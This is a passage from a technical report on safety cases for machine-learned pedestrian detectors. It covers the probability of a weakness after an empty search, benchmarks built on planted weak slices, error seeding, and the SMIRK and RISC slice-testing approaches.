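Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that the detector has an unacceptable weakness, and let *s* be the search sensitivity. The search can come back empty in two ways. Either a weakness exists and the analysts miss it, which has probability *q*(1 − *s*), or there is none, which has probability 1 − *q*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

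probability of a weakness after an empty search = *q*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*)

If 500 of 1,000 detectors have a weakness, *q* = 0.5. With *s* = 0.36, which is as low as some values researchers have measured in tests with known weak slices, the analysts find the weakness in 180 of the faulty detectors and miss it in 320. They also find nothing in the 500 sound detectors. Of the 820 detectors where they find nothing, 320 are faulty, so the search lowers the probability of a weakness only from 50% to 39%. With *s* = 0.95, the analysts miss just 25 faulty detectors, and the probability falls to 25 out of 525, or about 5%.

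The result also depends on how common serious weaknesses are before the search. If 90% of detectors at this stage of development have one, an empty search with a sensitivity of 0.95 still leaves a 31% probability that the detector has a serious weakness. The formula also assumes that analysts never report a weakness in a sound detector. If they reported one in a fifth of the sound detectors, only 400 sound detectors would have an empty search, and the 39% would rise to 44%.

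A single value of *s* can hide a kind of weakness that the search cannot detect. Suppose there are ten possible kinds of weakness, each with an independent 10% chance of being present. Before the search, the chance of at least one is 65%. If the search has a sensitivity of 0.95 to all ten, an empty result reduces this to about 5%. If it has the same sensitivity to nine but none to the tenth, such as a weakness on people lying down, the chance is about 14%, mostly from the tenth kind.

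These figures are illustrative and not suitable for use in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence would give practitioners trustworthy results. It criticizes proponents for usually presenting an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The calculation above has the same limitation. But for any value of *q*, a search with no sensitivity leaves the probability of a weakness unchanged.

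### More hours or a better search

The formula does not include hours searched, so search time can affect the result only by raising *s*, which visual inspection coverage does not measure. Weiß and colleagues do not report how long their inspection took or how to determine the expected number of hours.

A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose an analyst could recognise 60% of possible weaknesses from the available images and labels, and every ten hours of searching halves the chance that a recognisable weakness stays undiscovered. The expected time is 40 hours and *q* is again 0.5.

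| Hours without a finding | Visual inspection coverage | Search sensitivity | Probability that a weakness remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.56 | 30% |
| 80 | 1 | 0.60 | 29% |

The detector reaches its highest possible value while the probability of a weakness is still 30%. Another 40 hours of inspection would lower that probability by less than two percentage points, because the analyst has already found nearly everything the images and labels can reveal. If better labels raised the recognisable share from 60% to 90%, the same 40 hours would lower the probability to about 14%.

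A real analyst won't follow this curve exactly. Someone who knows the railway well may find a serious weakness in an hour, while someone who keeps testing the same few hypotheses may learn nothing after the first day, even though both would report their hours in the same way.

### Two searches with the same labels

A safety case could cite both the automatic slice search and the visual inspection. If each had a sensitivity of 0.36 and they failed independently, the chance that both missed a weakness would be 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, so their combined sensitivity would be 0.59. Two empty results would then reduce the probability of a weakness from 50% to 29%. If they always missed the same weaknesses, the inspection would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 39%, where the empty slice search alone had left it.

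The two searches in safe.trAIn were not independent, because the analysts worked with the labels that CLIP had generated for the automatic search and with images from the same public collection. If CLIP fails to recognise dark coats, SliceLine receives the wrong rows and the analyst's text query selects the wrong people. If the collection contains nobody lying on the track, neither search can show how the detector performs on such people.

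The overlap is only partial, because the analyst also looks at the images. In the example by Haedecke and colleagues, the analyst could see from the images that the detector had found people in or behind a tree but missed a large person in plain view. Inspection adds most when analysts make use of what they can see in the images, for example by examining a random sample of missed people before filtering by any label, or by labeling part of the data by hand and repeating their queries on it.

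Röhrig notes a wider gap in the project's argument, which is that safe.trAIn did not investigate how to qualify tools for safety work when developers cannot fully check their output. Developers of learned systems use many such tools, and CLIP is one of them. An error in CLIP's labels can hide a weakness from everyone who searches with those labels, even though it does not alter the detector.

### Confirmation bias

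Search sensitivity also depends on how much the analyst wants to find something. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, examined regulators' use of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarized the argument in a 2014 mailing-list post, where her first objection was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is, and reviewers have the same bias. Leveson adds that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit, and that few objective studies have compared safety cases with other forms of regulation.

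Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject other criticisms as based on false premises but call the one about bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod exploded in 2006, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, as finding that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

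Visual inspection coverage is especially prone to this problem. An analyst who works for the developer can raise the score by spending more hours and lower it only by finding something. Even an honest analyst may drop an awkward hypothesis a little early or accept a convenient explanation for a cluster of misses, which reduces *s* without changing the hours. According to Röhrig, assessing visual evidence such as heat maps depended strongly on subjective interpretation, and the project's choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds was not yet convincing.

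Leveson prefers prescribed procedures, arguing in a follow-up message that people who must follow a specific process cannot choose what information to give the regulator. An inspection could adopt part of this idea. The safety engineers would fix the minimum size, the tolerable error rates and a list of hypotheses before anyone opened the results, and the analysts would report the outcome of every hypothesis. The analysts would still need some unstructured time to look for the unexpected, since a completely prescribed inspection would lose its main advantage over the automatic search.

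A second analyst would also help. In a study by Greenwell and colleagues, two reviewers read a safety case for European air traffic, and both noticed a faulty inference that recurred throughout the document. Only one reviewer found each of the 14 other problems, so either reviewer working alone would have missed several, even after a careful reading.

Such comparisons can give a rough estimate of *s*. If two analysts search independently and the second finds only 3 of the first one's 12 weaknesses, the second analyst's sensitivity to weaknesses of this kind is around 0.25. The estimate will be too high if the analysts share labels, because both will tend to find the weaknesses that the labels make easy to see. The method also requires a detector with weaknesses to find, so it works best on early versions. Andrew Rae, replying to Leveson in the same discussion, proposed experiments on which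 types of error reviewers are good or bad at identifying. A safety case that relies on visual inspection needs the same information about its analysts.

### Inability arguments for frontier AI models

When developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something harmful, their evidence is that evaluators searched for the capability and failed to elicit it. Lee and colleagues credit Buhl and colleagues with introducing these inability arguments into the classification of safety cases, and describe a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. In the formula above, *q* becomes the probability that the model has the capability, and *s* the probability that the evaluators would have elicited it if the model had it. A team that tries only simple prompts may have a low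 *s* even after hundreds of hours. Lee and colleagues also note that a model's risks change with further training and with the software built around it, so a failed attempt on today's version is weaker evidence about a later one with better tools. Evaluators can estimate *s* most directly by trying their methods on models already known to have the capability, just as developers of pedestrian detectors can test a slice search on weaknesses they planted themselves.

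## Tests with known weak slices: how often search methods succeed

Developers can estimate a search method's sensitivity by training a copy of the model to do badly on a chosen slice, confirming that it does, and running the search on the copy without using their knowledge of the slice. The estimate is the share of these planted weaknesses that the search finds over many trials. For example, to test a search on the invented pedestrian detector, they could delete the labels of most people with umbrellas from the training data and see whether the search reports people with umbrellas as a weak slice.

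Developers usually plant a weakness by imitating a natural cause. They can make a slice rare in the training data, give many of its examples wrong labels, or let a misleading clue accompany the right answer. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists real cases of each. For example, some networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment, and often failed on patients without one.

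### When a weakness counts as found

A search rarely returns exactly the planted slice, so each benchmark needs a rule for what counts as a match. Suppose 1,000 people in the test carry umbrellas, and the search returns a group of 500 people, 400 of whom carry one.

- *Precision* is the share of the reported group that belongs to the planted slice: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- *Recall* is the share of the planted slice that the group contains: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
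- The *Jaccard coefficient* measures overlap. It divides the people in both sets by the people in either: 400 of 1,100, or 0.36.
- *Precision@10* is the precision among the ten members that the method ranks as most typical. If nine of them carry umbrellas, it is 0.9.

A benchmark that requires 80% precision would count this weakness as found, but one that also requires 80% recall would not. Precision@10 suits a developer who looks at a few images and guesses what they have in common, but it ignores the other 490 people in the group. Benchmarks usually score the best match among all the groups a method reports, so a method that reports more groups has more chances to score well.

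### The first large benchmarks

Domino uses CLIP to represent each image, then groups images that look alike, have the same label and receive the same prediction. It also picks a phrase to describe each group. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They included a trained model in the test only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. Domino found 36% of the 1,235 planted weaknesses, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

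The 36% depends on the mix of weaknesses. Misleading clues account for 706 of the 1,235 cases, wrong labels for 327 and rare slices for 202. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that rare slices were generally the hardest to find, so 36% may be too high for a weakness like the one involving dark coats at dusk, which affects 1% of pedestrians. For misleading clues in photographs, Domino did worse than a simple method that sorts images by their true and predicted class.

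The figure could also be too low for other weaknesses. A trained model may have natural weak slices besides the planted one, and a search that finds those instead fails the test. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models whose other errors were random, and the search often did better on these models. They warn that tools like theirs could give developers "a false sense of security".

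Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built a benchmark, SpotCheck, in which they knew every weakness. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained 100 networks to detect squares in them. They gave wrong labels to certain kinds of picture, such as those with both a square and a circle. Each network had one to three weaknesses, and it got almost every picture within them wrong but about 99% of the others right.

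Each search method could report ten groups. It counted as finding a weakness if the groups with at least 80% precision together covered at least 80% of that weakness. Plumb and colleagues then repeated the test on COCO, a large public collection of photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Weaknesses found, simple shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
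|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the more lenient rule. Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high error in the model's internal representation, fell from second place to third. A developer who chose a method by its score on simple shapes could therefore choose badly for street scenes.

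Even the results on photographs may overstate how often the methods succeed. Plumb and colleagues tried to plant weaknesses in 90 networks but had to leave out the 25 that didn't learn all of them. The remaining 65 had fewer narrowly defined weaknesses, such as "elephants with people", which were harder for the methods to find than broad ones such as "zebras". On the other hand, the photograph networks probably had natural weaknesses too, which may have drawn the search away from the planted ones.

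The methods also found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a network had several, often because they merged two or three into one group. In the tests with simple shapes, all of them did worse on weaknesses that depended on the square's position in the picture.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *CB-SLICE*. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people can name, such as a bird's size, and then derive the answer from those predictions. The method groups the model's errors by the properties involved. The table shows Precision@10 for one way of training these models, on four datasets with known weak slices. In one of them, Waterbirds, the network does worse on land birds in front of water.

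| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues also measured the precision of the whole group that best matched each known slice, meaning the share of its images that belonged to the slice. On Waterbirds, Domino's average precision fell from 0.72 for the top ten images to 0.17 for the whole group, while CB-SLICE's fell only from 0.78 to 0.70. A developer who retrained on everything in Domino's group would mostly be using images from outside the known slice.

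CB-SLICE had an important advantage because the model had learned to predict the properties that defined the weak slices, including the background for Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate labels for such properties. The SliceLine-based search from safe.trAIn has the same limit. The four datasets also contain only eight known weak slices in total. Repeating each test five times reduced the effect of chance in training but did not add new kinds of weakness.

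Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino's algorithm to use the written reports and technical data that accompany chest X-rays. They planted one weakness of each kind and repeated each experiment 100 times. As a baseline, they calculated the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property, which is the precision that picking errors at random would achieve on average.

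The baseline is too easy to beat, however, because Liu and colleagues let the framework report up to five groups and scored only the best one. The last column shows how random picking would score on average with the same advantage, taking the best of five random groups of ten misclassified images. These scores are calculated from the published baseline.

| Planted weakness | Images only | Technical data only | Reports and technical data | Published baseline | Best of five random groups |
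|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading clue | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Rare slice | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The scores for the rare slice are better than this stricter baseline, but none of the seven combinations of inputs that Liu and colleagues tried reached it for the other two weaknesses. The comparison is slightly unfair to the framework, which searched all the images and not only the errors, but an analyst could start from the errors too. The 0.91 is also easy to explain, because the rare slice consisted of X-rays taken from the side and the technical data record the direction of view.

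In these tests the planted slice made up 20% of the test images. When Liu and colleagues raised the share to 30% for the weakness caused by wrong labels, the scores improved significantly. A slice containing 1% of the pedestrians would presumably be much harder to find.

All these benchmarks concern networks that classify whole images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for object detection and segmentation, built from errors that real networks had made. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 42 weak slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice. The paper's search method asks a language model for possible weaknesses, uses a second model to score how well each object fits the description, and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises.

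On the detection slices, the new method reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which combines simple labels. It also found 19 of the 21 known slices (90%), while HiBug2 found 15 (71%). The new method needed 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations, about two-thirds of them unrelated to any known slice. Few teams would examine a list that long, so the 71% overstates what developers would learn from HiBug2.

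The 90% is the most encouraging figure so far for a pedestrian detector, but the test was easier than a real search. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check whether a reported slice was related to a known one, which is a loose criterion. They also corrected all the networks' errors that fell outside the defined slices. A real detector's scattered errors would remain and could obscure the pattern. The benchmark also contains only weaknesses that three experts could recognise.

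### The hats in CelebA

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared Domino, Spotlight and SVM-FD with their own search using perfect labels, on the image classifier that often failed to recognise people wearing hats. SVM-FD looks for a direction in CLIP's representation along which errors become more common. They measured how much each method's top slice overlapped with each of the five worst slices from the perfect-label search, all of which involved hats.

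| Method | People in top slice | Error rate | Jaccard coefficients | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 | 33% |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 | 24% |

The low overlap may mean that the methods missed the weakness on hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that the methods may instead have found weaknesses outside the named dimensions. They also doubt that a single property could explain 64% of the misses, so Domino's slice is probably too broad to act on.

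For Spotlight, the published numbers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that it found much of the hat weakness without naming it. The fifth slice from the perfect-label search contains 9,795 people who wear hats and are not bald. A coefficient of 0.31 between this slice and Spotlight's 4,050 people means that they share about 3,280 people, so about 80% of Spotlight's slice wore hats, compared with about 5% of the whole collection.

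The coefficient is low because the two slices differ in size and purpose. Even if everyone in Spotlight's slice had also been in the larger perfect-label slice, the coefficient would have been only 0.41. Spotlight picks out the failures, while the perfect-label slice includes everyone with the property, including the 56% whom the classifier recognised.

By the same calculation, just over a third of the people in Domino's slice wear hats. That is a clear signal, but both original readings remain possible for the rest of the slice. The SVM-FD figures don't fit the full collection, since 43% of 2,642 people would be only about 10% of all misses. They probably come from a smaller set of photographs, which would make the calculation unreliable. However, SVM-FD's own description of its slice did mention hats.

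Whether a search counts as finding this weakness therefore depends on the test. Spotlight's slice would pass one that required 80% precision but fail one that also required 50% recall.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Error seeding uses planted weaknesses to estimate how many natural ones a search has missed. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010), Mills developed the technique in 1972 to estimate the number of errors in a computer program. One team member adds errors, and another looks for them.

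Suppose developers plant 20 weaknesses in a pedestrian detector, and the search finds 12 of them (60%) along with 15 natural ones. If it finds natural weaknesses at the same rate, there are about 15 / 0.6 = 25 natural weaknesses, of which about 10 remain undiscovered.

With only twenty trials, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of natural weaknesses between about 19 and 42 and the number still undiscovered between 4 and 27. These ranges are too narrow, because the number of natural weaknesses found also depends on chance. If there were 25, a search with a sensitivity of 60% could find 10 or 20 instead of 15.

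The estimate also depends on the mix of weaknesses. Suppose half of the 20 planted weaknesses involve properties in the metadata and half do not, and the search finds all 10 of those that do and 2 of those that do not. If 14 of the 15 natural findings involve labelled properties, estimating each kind separately gives 14 and 5 natural weaknesses, or 19 in total. If only 9 do, it gives 9 and 30, or 39 in total. The overall success rate of 12 in 20 gives 25 in both cases, which would be wrong, so developers should estimate each kind separately where they have enough data.

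A count of remaining weaknesses also does not measure risk. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that converting a count of software faults into a reliability figure requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of use occurs and is notoriously hard to estimate. For the detector, this would mean knowing how often the car meets people from slices that nobody has identified.

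### Are planted weaknesses as hard to find as natural ones?

The estimate depends on the assumption that they are. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that anyone could ensure this for a neural network, given the size of the models and the complexity of the visual world.

Studies of spreadsheet-checking tools suggest that success at finding planted errors may not carry over to errors people make naturally. In two earlier studies with planted errors, the best tool found 84% in one, and 11 tools averaged 27% in the other. Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Five other students ran two tools on the spreadsheets and judged whether each error had received a useful warning. They recorded only 5 useful warnings in 970 judgements, or about 0.5%. That percentage counts the same tool output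 five times, once for each student, but even 5 warnings in the 194 combinations of error and tool would be under 3%. Most of the errors were mistakes in planning the calculation, which may leave nothing in the spreadsheet that a tool could recognise.

People who inspected the same spreadsheets found 56% of the errors, similar to their success rate with planted ones. The assumption held for people but failed badly for the tools. Aurigemma and Panko also cite a contrary study of 50 business spreadsheets, in which tools found about 80% of all the errors discovered. They suspect that its inspectors, who spent little more than three hours on each spreadsheet, missed many errors that tools cannot find.

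*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that the number of small planted faults a test misses closely tracks the number of real defects left in the program. This assumes that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones. The assumption is plausible for programs, where testers can alter every instruction in turn, but Goldman and Tsotsos question whether changing a network's weights is equivalent to the network never having learned a feature. Even if the argument held for networks, the paper claims only that counts of missed faults rank programs correctly by how many defects remain. That would help developers choose between two searches but would not justify the figure of 25.

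The evidence suggests that planted weak slices are often easier to find than natural ones. The networks in SpotCheck failed almost completely on the planted slices, whereas the invented detector still finds 70% of people in dark coats at dusk. Developers can plant only weaknesses they can describe, so the test leaves out those that nobody can describe. Plumb and colleagues consider it an open question whether planted weaknesses differ from natural ones in ways that affect the search.

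Planted weaknesses could also be harder to find than natural ones, because a randomly chosen combination of properties may be more obscure than the weaknesses a detector develops on its own. Until someone compares the two on the same detector, developers should treat the estimate of 25 as a rough minimum. If the search found natural weaknesses only half as often as planted ones, the estimate would be 50.

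### What a safety case could cite

Published scores are weak evidence of how well a search method will work on a particular detector. Domino's success rate ranged from 36% to 64% across its own benchmark and the two tests by Plumb and colleagues. The tasks and matching rules differed, and none of these tests involved pedestrian detection. Developers could cite such results in a safety case to explain their choice of method, but to support a sensitivity figure they need to test the method on their own detector and data.

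A useful claim from such a test would be quite narrow, for example that the search found 12 of 20 planted weaknesses when analysts read the first 30 slices on the list, and that each weakness affected about 1% of pedestrians and raised their miss rate to at least 10%. A cautious developer would use the lower confidence limit of 36% in Bayes' rule instead of the measured 60%. The result would not cover a slice with a 6% miss rate, even though such a slice would also break the 5% limit in Goal 3. To cover it, the developers would have to plant weaknesses that mild too.

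Someone other than the analysts should choose the weaknesses, including some that depend on properties missing from the metadata. The team should fix the matching rule and the search settings in advance. If it tried several settings and reported the best result, it would overstate the sensitivity. Plumb and colleagues found two settings of Spotlight that performed almost equally on average but differed significantly in how well they found broad and narrow weaknesses.

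High sensitivity takes many trials to demonstrate. Finding 20 out of 20 planted weaknesses shows, with 95% confidence, only that sensitivity to weaknesses of that kind is above 86%. Showing that it is above 95% would take finding 59 out of 59. Developers could save training time by planting several weaknesses in each copy of the detector, but the search would probably find a smaller share of them, as it did in SpotCheck.

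## SMIRK and RISC: testing slices chosen in advance

Developers can fix a list of slices before the test, measure the detector on each one and compare the result with a limit, as in SMIRK, a published safety case, and RISC, a test protocol from 2026. Every slice on the list is then tested, whether or not a search by an algorithm or an analyst would have found it. However, the test provides no evidence about slices that are not on the list, and a good result on a listed slice may rest on very little data.

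### The AMLAS process

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. It brakes when radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision and a neural network recognises a pedestrian in the camera image. A group of Swedish research institutes and companies built it so that they could publish a complete safety case. They limited the ODD to a single-lane country road on a clear day, with a car speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

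The group followed AMLAS, a process from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument in GSN, and the six arguments draw on 34 documents. Slice tests belong to the fifth stage, verification. In SMIRK, its argument looks like this:

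- Goal 5.1: The network satisfies all its safety requirements.
  - Goal 5.2: The verification was independent of the development.
    - Evidence: the verification log.
  - Strategy: argue from tests.
    - Goal 5.3: The network satisfies the requirements on the verification data.
      - Goal 5.4: The test results demonstrate this.
        - Evidence: the test results, including those for each slice.
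      - Goal 5.5: The verification data are sufficient for the intent of the requirements within the ODD.
        - Evidence: the verification log, which lists the slices.
      - Goal 5.6: The test platform is representative of the one on which the system will run.
        - Evidence: the verification log.

The evidence for Goal 5.2 is good because one company led the network's development, and engineers from another, who had no part in it, led the verification. Goal 5.5 is harder to support. No goal explicitly covers slices outside the list, so the claim that they are free of weaknesses depends entirely on the word "sufficient". According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the team chose its slices by analysing the available technology and by considering ethics, especially fairness.

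AMLAS requires evidence that covers the relevant dimensions of variability "and combinations thereof", so a list of single properties is not enough. Hawkins and colleagues give a road-sign example with 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and occlusion. They concede that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems and ask developers to explain why the gaps do not matter.

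They also want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. SMIRK's verification data came from the same 616 scripted scenarios as its training data, with different simulated people in them. That tests whether the network can recognise a new person in a familiar scene, but does little to find other realistic failures.

SMIRK's tests of the whole braking system do combine conditions. The team reduced 2,430 possible scenarios to 25. These can't cover every pair of conditions, although the team reports that they do, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one of the 25 scenarios has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car.

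The SMIRK team calls its safety case complete in the sense that it supplied all 34 documents AMLAS prescribes. But a team can do that and still overlook a weakness, which supports the doubts Zeller and Schnitzer expressed about even this narrow case.

### Requirements and results

The network sometimes mistakes a simple shape, such as a pyramid, for a person. To keep the car from braking for such objects, SMIRK has a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. The filter uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image shows something unfamiliar. Once the filter rejects an object, it stays rejected.

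The table compares four requirements with the results on the verification data, which contain 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

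Two further requirements limit position error to 50 cm and processing time to 100 milliseconds per image. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took about 52 milliseconds.

The verification team concluded that the system met every requirement, but the fourth limit is reported inconsistently. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, which allows 1% to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The filtered system's 2.3% is within the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% limit. Without the filter, the network makes too many false detections, so neither the filtered nor the unfiltered system meets all the requirements as written. The 3% may be a slip or an undocumented change, and an assessor would have to ask which.

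Four more requirements concern robustness. The network must perform as required everywhere in the ODD and must recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. These requirements have no numerical limits of their own, so the slices provide much of the evidence for them.

### Nine slices

The first of SMIRK's nine slices is the whole verification set. The miss rates here are calculated from the published counts, and each "pedestrian" is one image of a person.

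| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed by network alone | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 m or further | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Males | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Females | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

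The occluded slice is clearly weak, with a miss rate of 16%. "Occluded" here means that the person touches the edge of the image while entering or leaving the camera's view, so the result doesn't cover people hidden behind parked cars, a case the ODD excludes anyway. The miss rate is more than twice the 7% limit, but the limit applies to the average within 50 metres, and these 1,031 images are too few to raise that average much.

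The team recorded this weakness in an erroneous behaviour log. The argument for the sixth stage uses that log and relies on the filter to deal with predicted errors. But the filter can only stop the car from braking, so it cannot help with a person the network has missed, and it raised the misses on occluded people from 165 to 226. The human driver, who is supposed to be watching the road, limits the danger, so the team's hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable. A driverless car or train would need another safeguard for people the network misses.

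The log also records the weakness on children, which occurs almost entirely when they are far from the car. With the filter on, the system missed 24% of children beyond 80 metres and only 0.6% of those closer. The slice for people at 50 metres or further doesn't show this, because its counts stop at 80 metres. That cut-off is mostly reasonable, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in the four seconds before a predicted collision. But if the pedestrian is running towards the car at 4 m/s, the two are about 94 metres apart when those four seconds begin.

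### The road worker

The team called children the most troublesome slice and checked separately that the system met its requirements for them. Within 80 metres, the filtered system does far worse on males. The filter raised the number of missed males from 54 to 2,600, and the safety case does not discuss this increase.

The only simulated people in the verification data are a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker, so "males" refers to the construction worker. The extra misses seem specific to him, because the filter added only ten misses in an earlier test with a different man. The autoencoder was trained on three other adults, none of them a road worker, so he probably looked unlike the people in its training data.

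All the misses that the filter added were of people closer than 50 metres. Each person appears in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the close images should show the construction worker. The filter added 2,546 misses on him, about 9% of those images, which exceeds the 7% limit. The two published slices that contain these images have miss rates of 3.8% and 3.4%, both below the limit. The weakness appears only when distance and person are combined, as in the earlier example of dark coats and umbrellas.

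This result is awkward for a system meant for roads, where cars are likely to encounter construction workers. The team deserves credit for making its safety case public so that anyone can find the result, since most safety cases are confidential. Elsewhere, the team had several people inspect its documents independently and compared their findings to estimate how much work remained. It could have asked two analysts to inspect the slice results in the same way.

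### How RISC chooses its slices

While SMIRK's slices came from a team's discussions, RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage) begins by prompting a language model. Hüger developed it at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, within the Safe AI Engineering project, and describes it in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (2026). It is meant to stop engineers from forgetting obvious dangers when they plan a test with a limited budget.

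The steps are:

1. A language model suggests dangerous conditions for the system and gives reasons for each.
2. Engineers review the list and decide which conditions to keep.
3. They write a simple rule for recognising each condition, such as low average brightness for night.
4. A program applies the rules to the available images and gives each image a risk score.
5. The engineers test the detector on the images with the highest scores.
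6. They report the results together with how well the test covered each slice.

The risk score of an image *x* is

*r(x)* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>(x)* + *λu(x)*

Here *z<sub>i</sub>(x)* is 1 if the image belongs to slice *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that slice. The optional last term adds points for signs of uncertainty or poor image quality. A slice's weight should rise with the severity of a miss, how often the condition occurs, and the risk that good average results make people trust the system too much. It should fall if the condition is easy to detect.

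In Hüger's trial, GPT-5.5 Thinking was prompted for 15 to 25 slices, and six remained after the review. A slice for people at pedestrian crossings was dropped because no simple rule could recognise it reliably. The prompt also limited the model to slices that simple signals could approximate. This limit keeps the effort low, but it may exclude conditions such as dark clothing or lying on the road because they are hard to measure, however dangerous they are. A safety case using RISC should list the slices that the engineers rejected for this reason.

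The trial used 1,000 street images from the Zenseact Open Dataset and a budget of 200. The table shows each slice's weight and how common it was before and after selection.

| Slice | Weight | Share of the 1,000 images | Share of the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a vehicle (possible occlusion) | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant person | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
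| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

An image with a small person, a crowd and a possible occlusion scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46, the highest score in the trial. Adding the weights sensibly favours images in which several conditions occur together, but it excluded all three glare images in the pool. Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were uncommon in these 1,000 images. A safety test should instead consider how common they are on the road. Too little glare in the data is a reason to look harder for it.

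### From 34.0% to 98.5%

Hüger's main result is that risk-based selection raised the discovery rate for critical failures from 34.0% to 98.5%. This rate is the share of the 200 chosen images that belong to at least one risk slice and in which the detector missed at least one pedestrian.

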